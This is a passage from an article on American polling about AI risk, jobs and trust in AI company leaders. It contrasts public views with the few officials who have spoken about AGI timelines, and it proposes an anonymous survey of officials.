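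Party also explains some of the difference. In a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump's reassurances are therefore closer to the views of his own voters than to those of the country. Even so, the AP-NORC poll found worry about the speed of AI development in both parties.

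Officials' optimism and the public's expectations conflict most directly over jobs. Kratsios was optimistic about jobs in May. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults that Axios and the polling company CivicScience conducted between October 1 and 26. Respondents expected AI to increase economic growth but not employment, and the survey's overall index of feeling about AI was mildly negative, at 42 out of 100. Most respondents seem to accept the administration's claim that AI will make the country richer but to doubt that they will share in the gains. Eugenie Park (2026) found for the Pew Research Center, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, that young adults have become more anxious about this.

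Distrust may partly explain why the public discounts predictions that officials take seriously. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Cabinet members hear from those leaders in person. An official who has seen an unreleased model find flaws in a bank's software has more reason to believe its maker than a voter who has only read the announcement.

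### The officials missing from the polls

None of these surveys sampled members of Congress, their staff, civil servants or senior national security officials as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes policy researchers, but the published medians do not separate their answers from the rest. The evidence that officials expect AGI soon is therefore limited to what a few of them have chosen to say.

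The sample of officials is small and unusual. It consists mainly of Buchanan, Sullivan and Bessent, with Sacks and Krishnan on the other side. Most of their colleagues have said nothing about dates, and officials who discuss AI in public are usually those who work on it. Any difference between their views and those of American adults may therefore reflect their work on AI rather than the views of the government as a whole.

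Someone could run a better test fairly cheaply by giving officials the question that Anthropic's researchers gave the public. The question is about whether AI will have a specific ability by a specific year, and officials could answer it without secret information. The answers would need to be anonymous, because an official who publicly predicted that AI would soon match Nobel laureates would make news and might contradict the president.

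Even so, the results would be fragile. If 20 senior officials replied, one changed answer would move the total by 5 percentage points, as much as the national figure changed between August and September. The results would also go out of date faster than those of an ordinary poll. A survey of the White House and intelligence leadership in February 2026 would have included Sacks, Krishnan, Susie Wiles and Tulsi Gabbard, and by the end of November all four had left the posts they held then.
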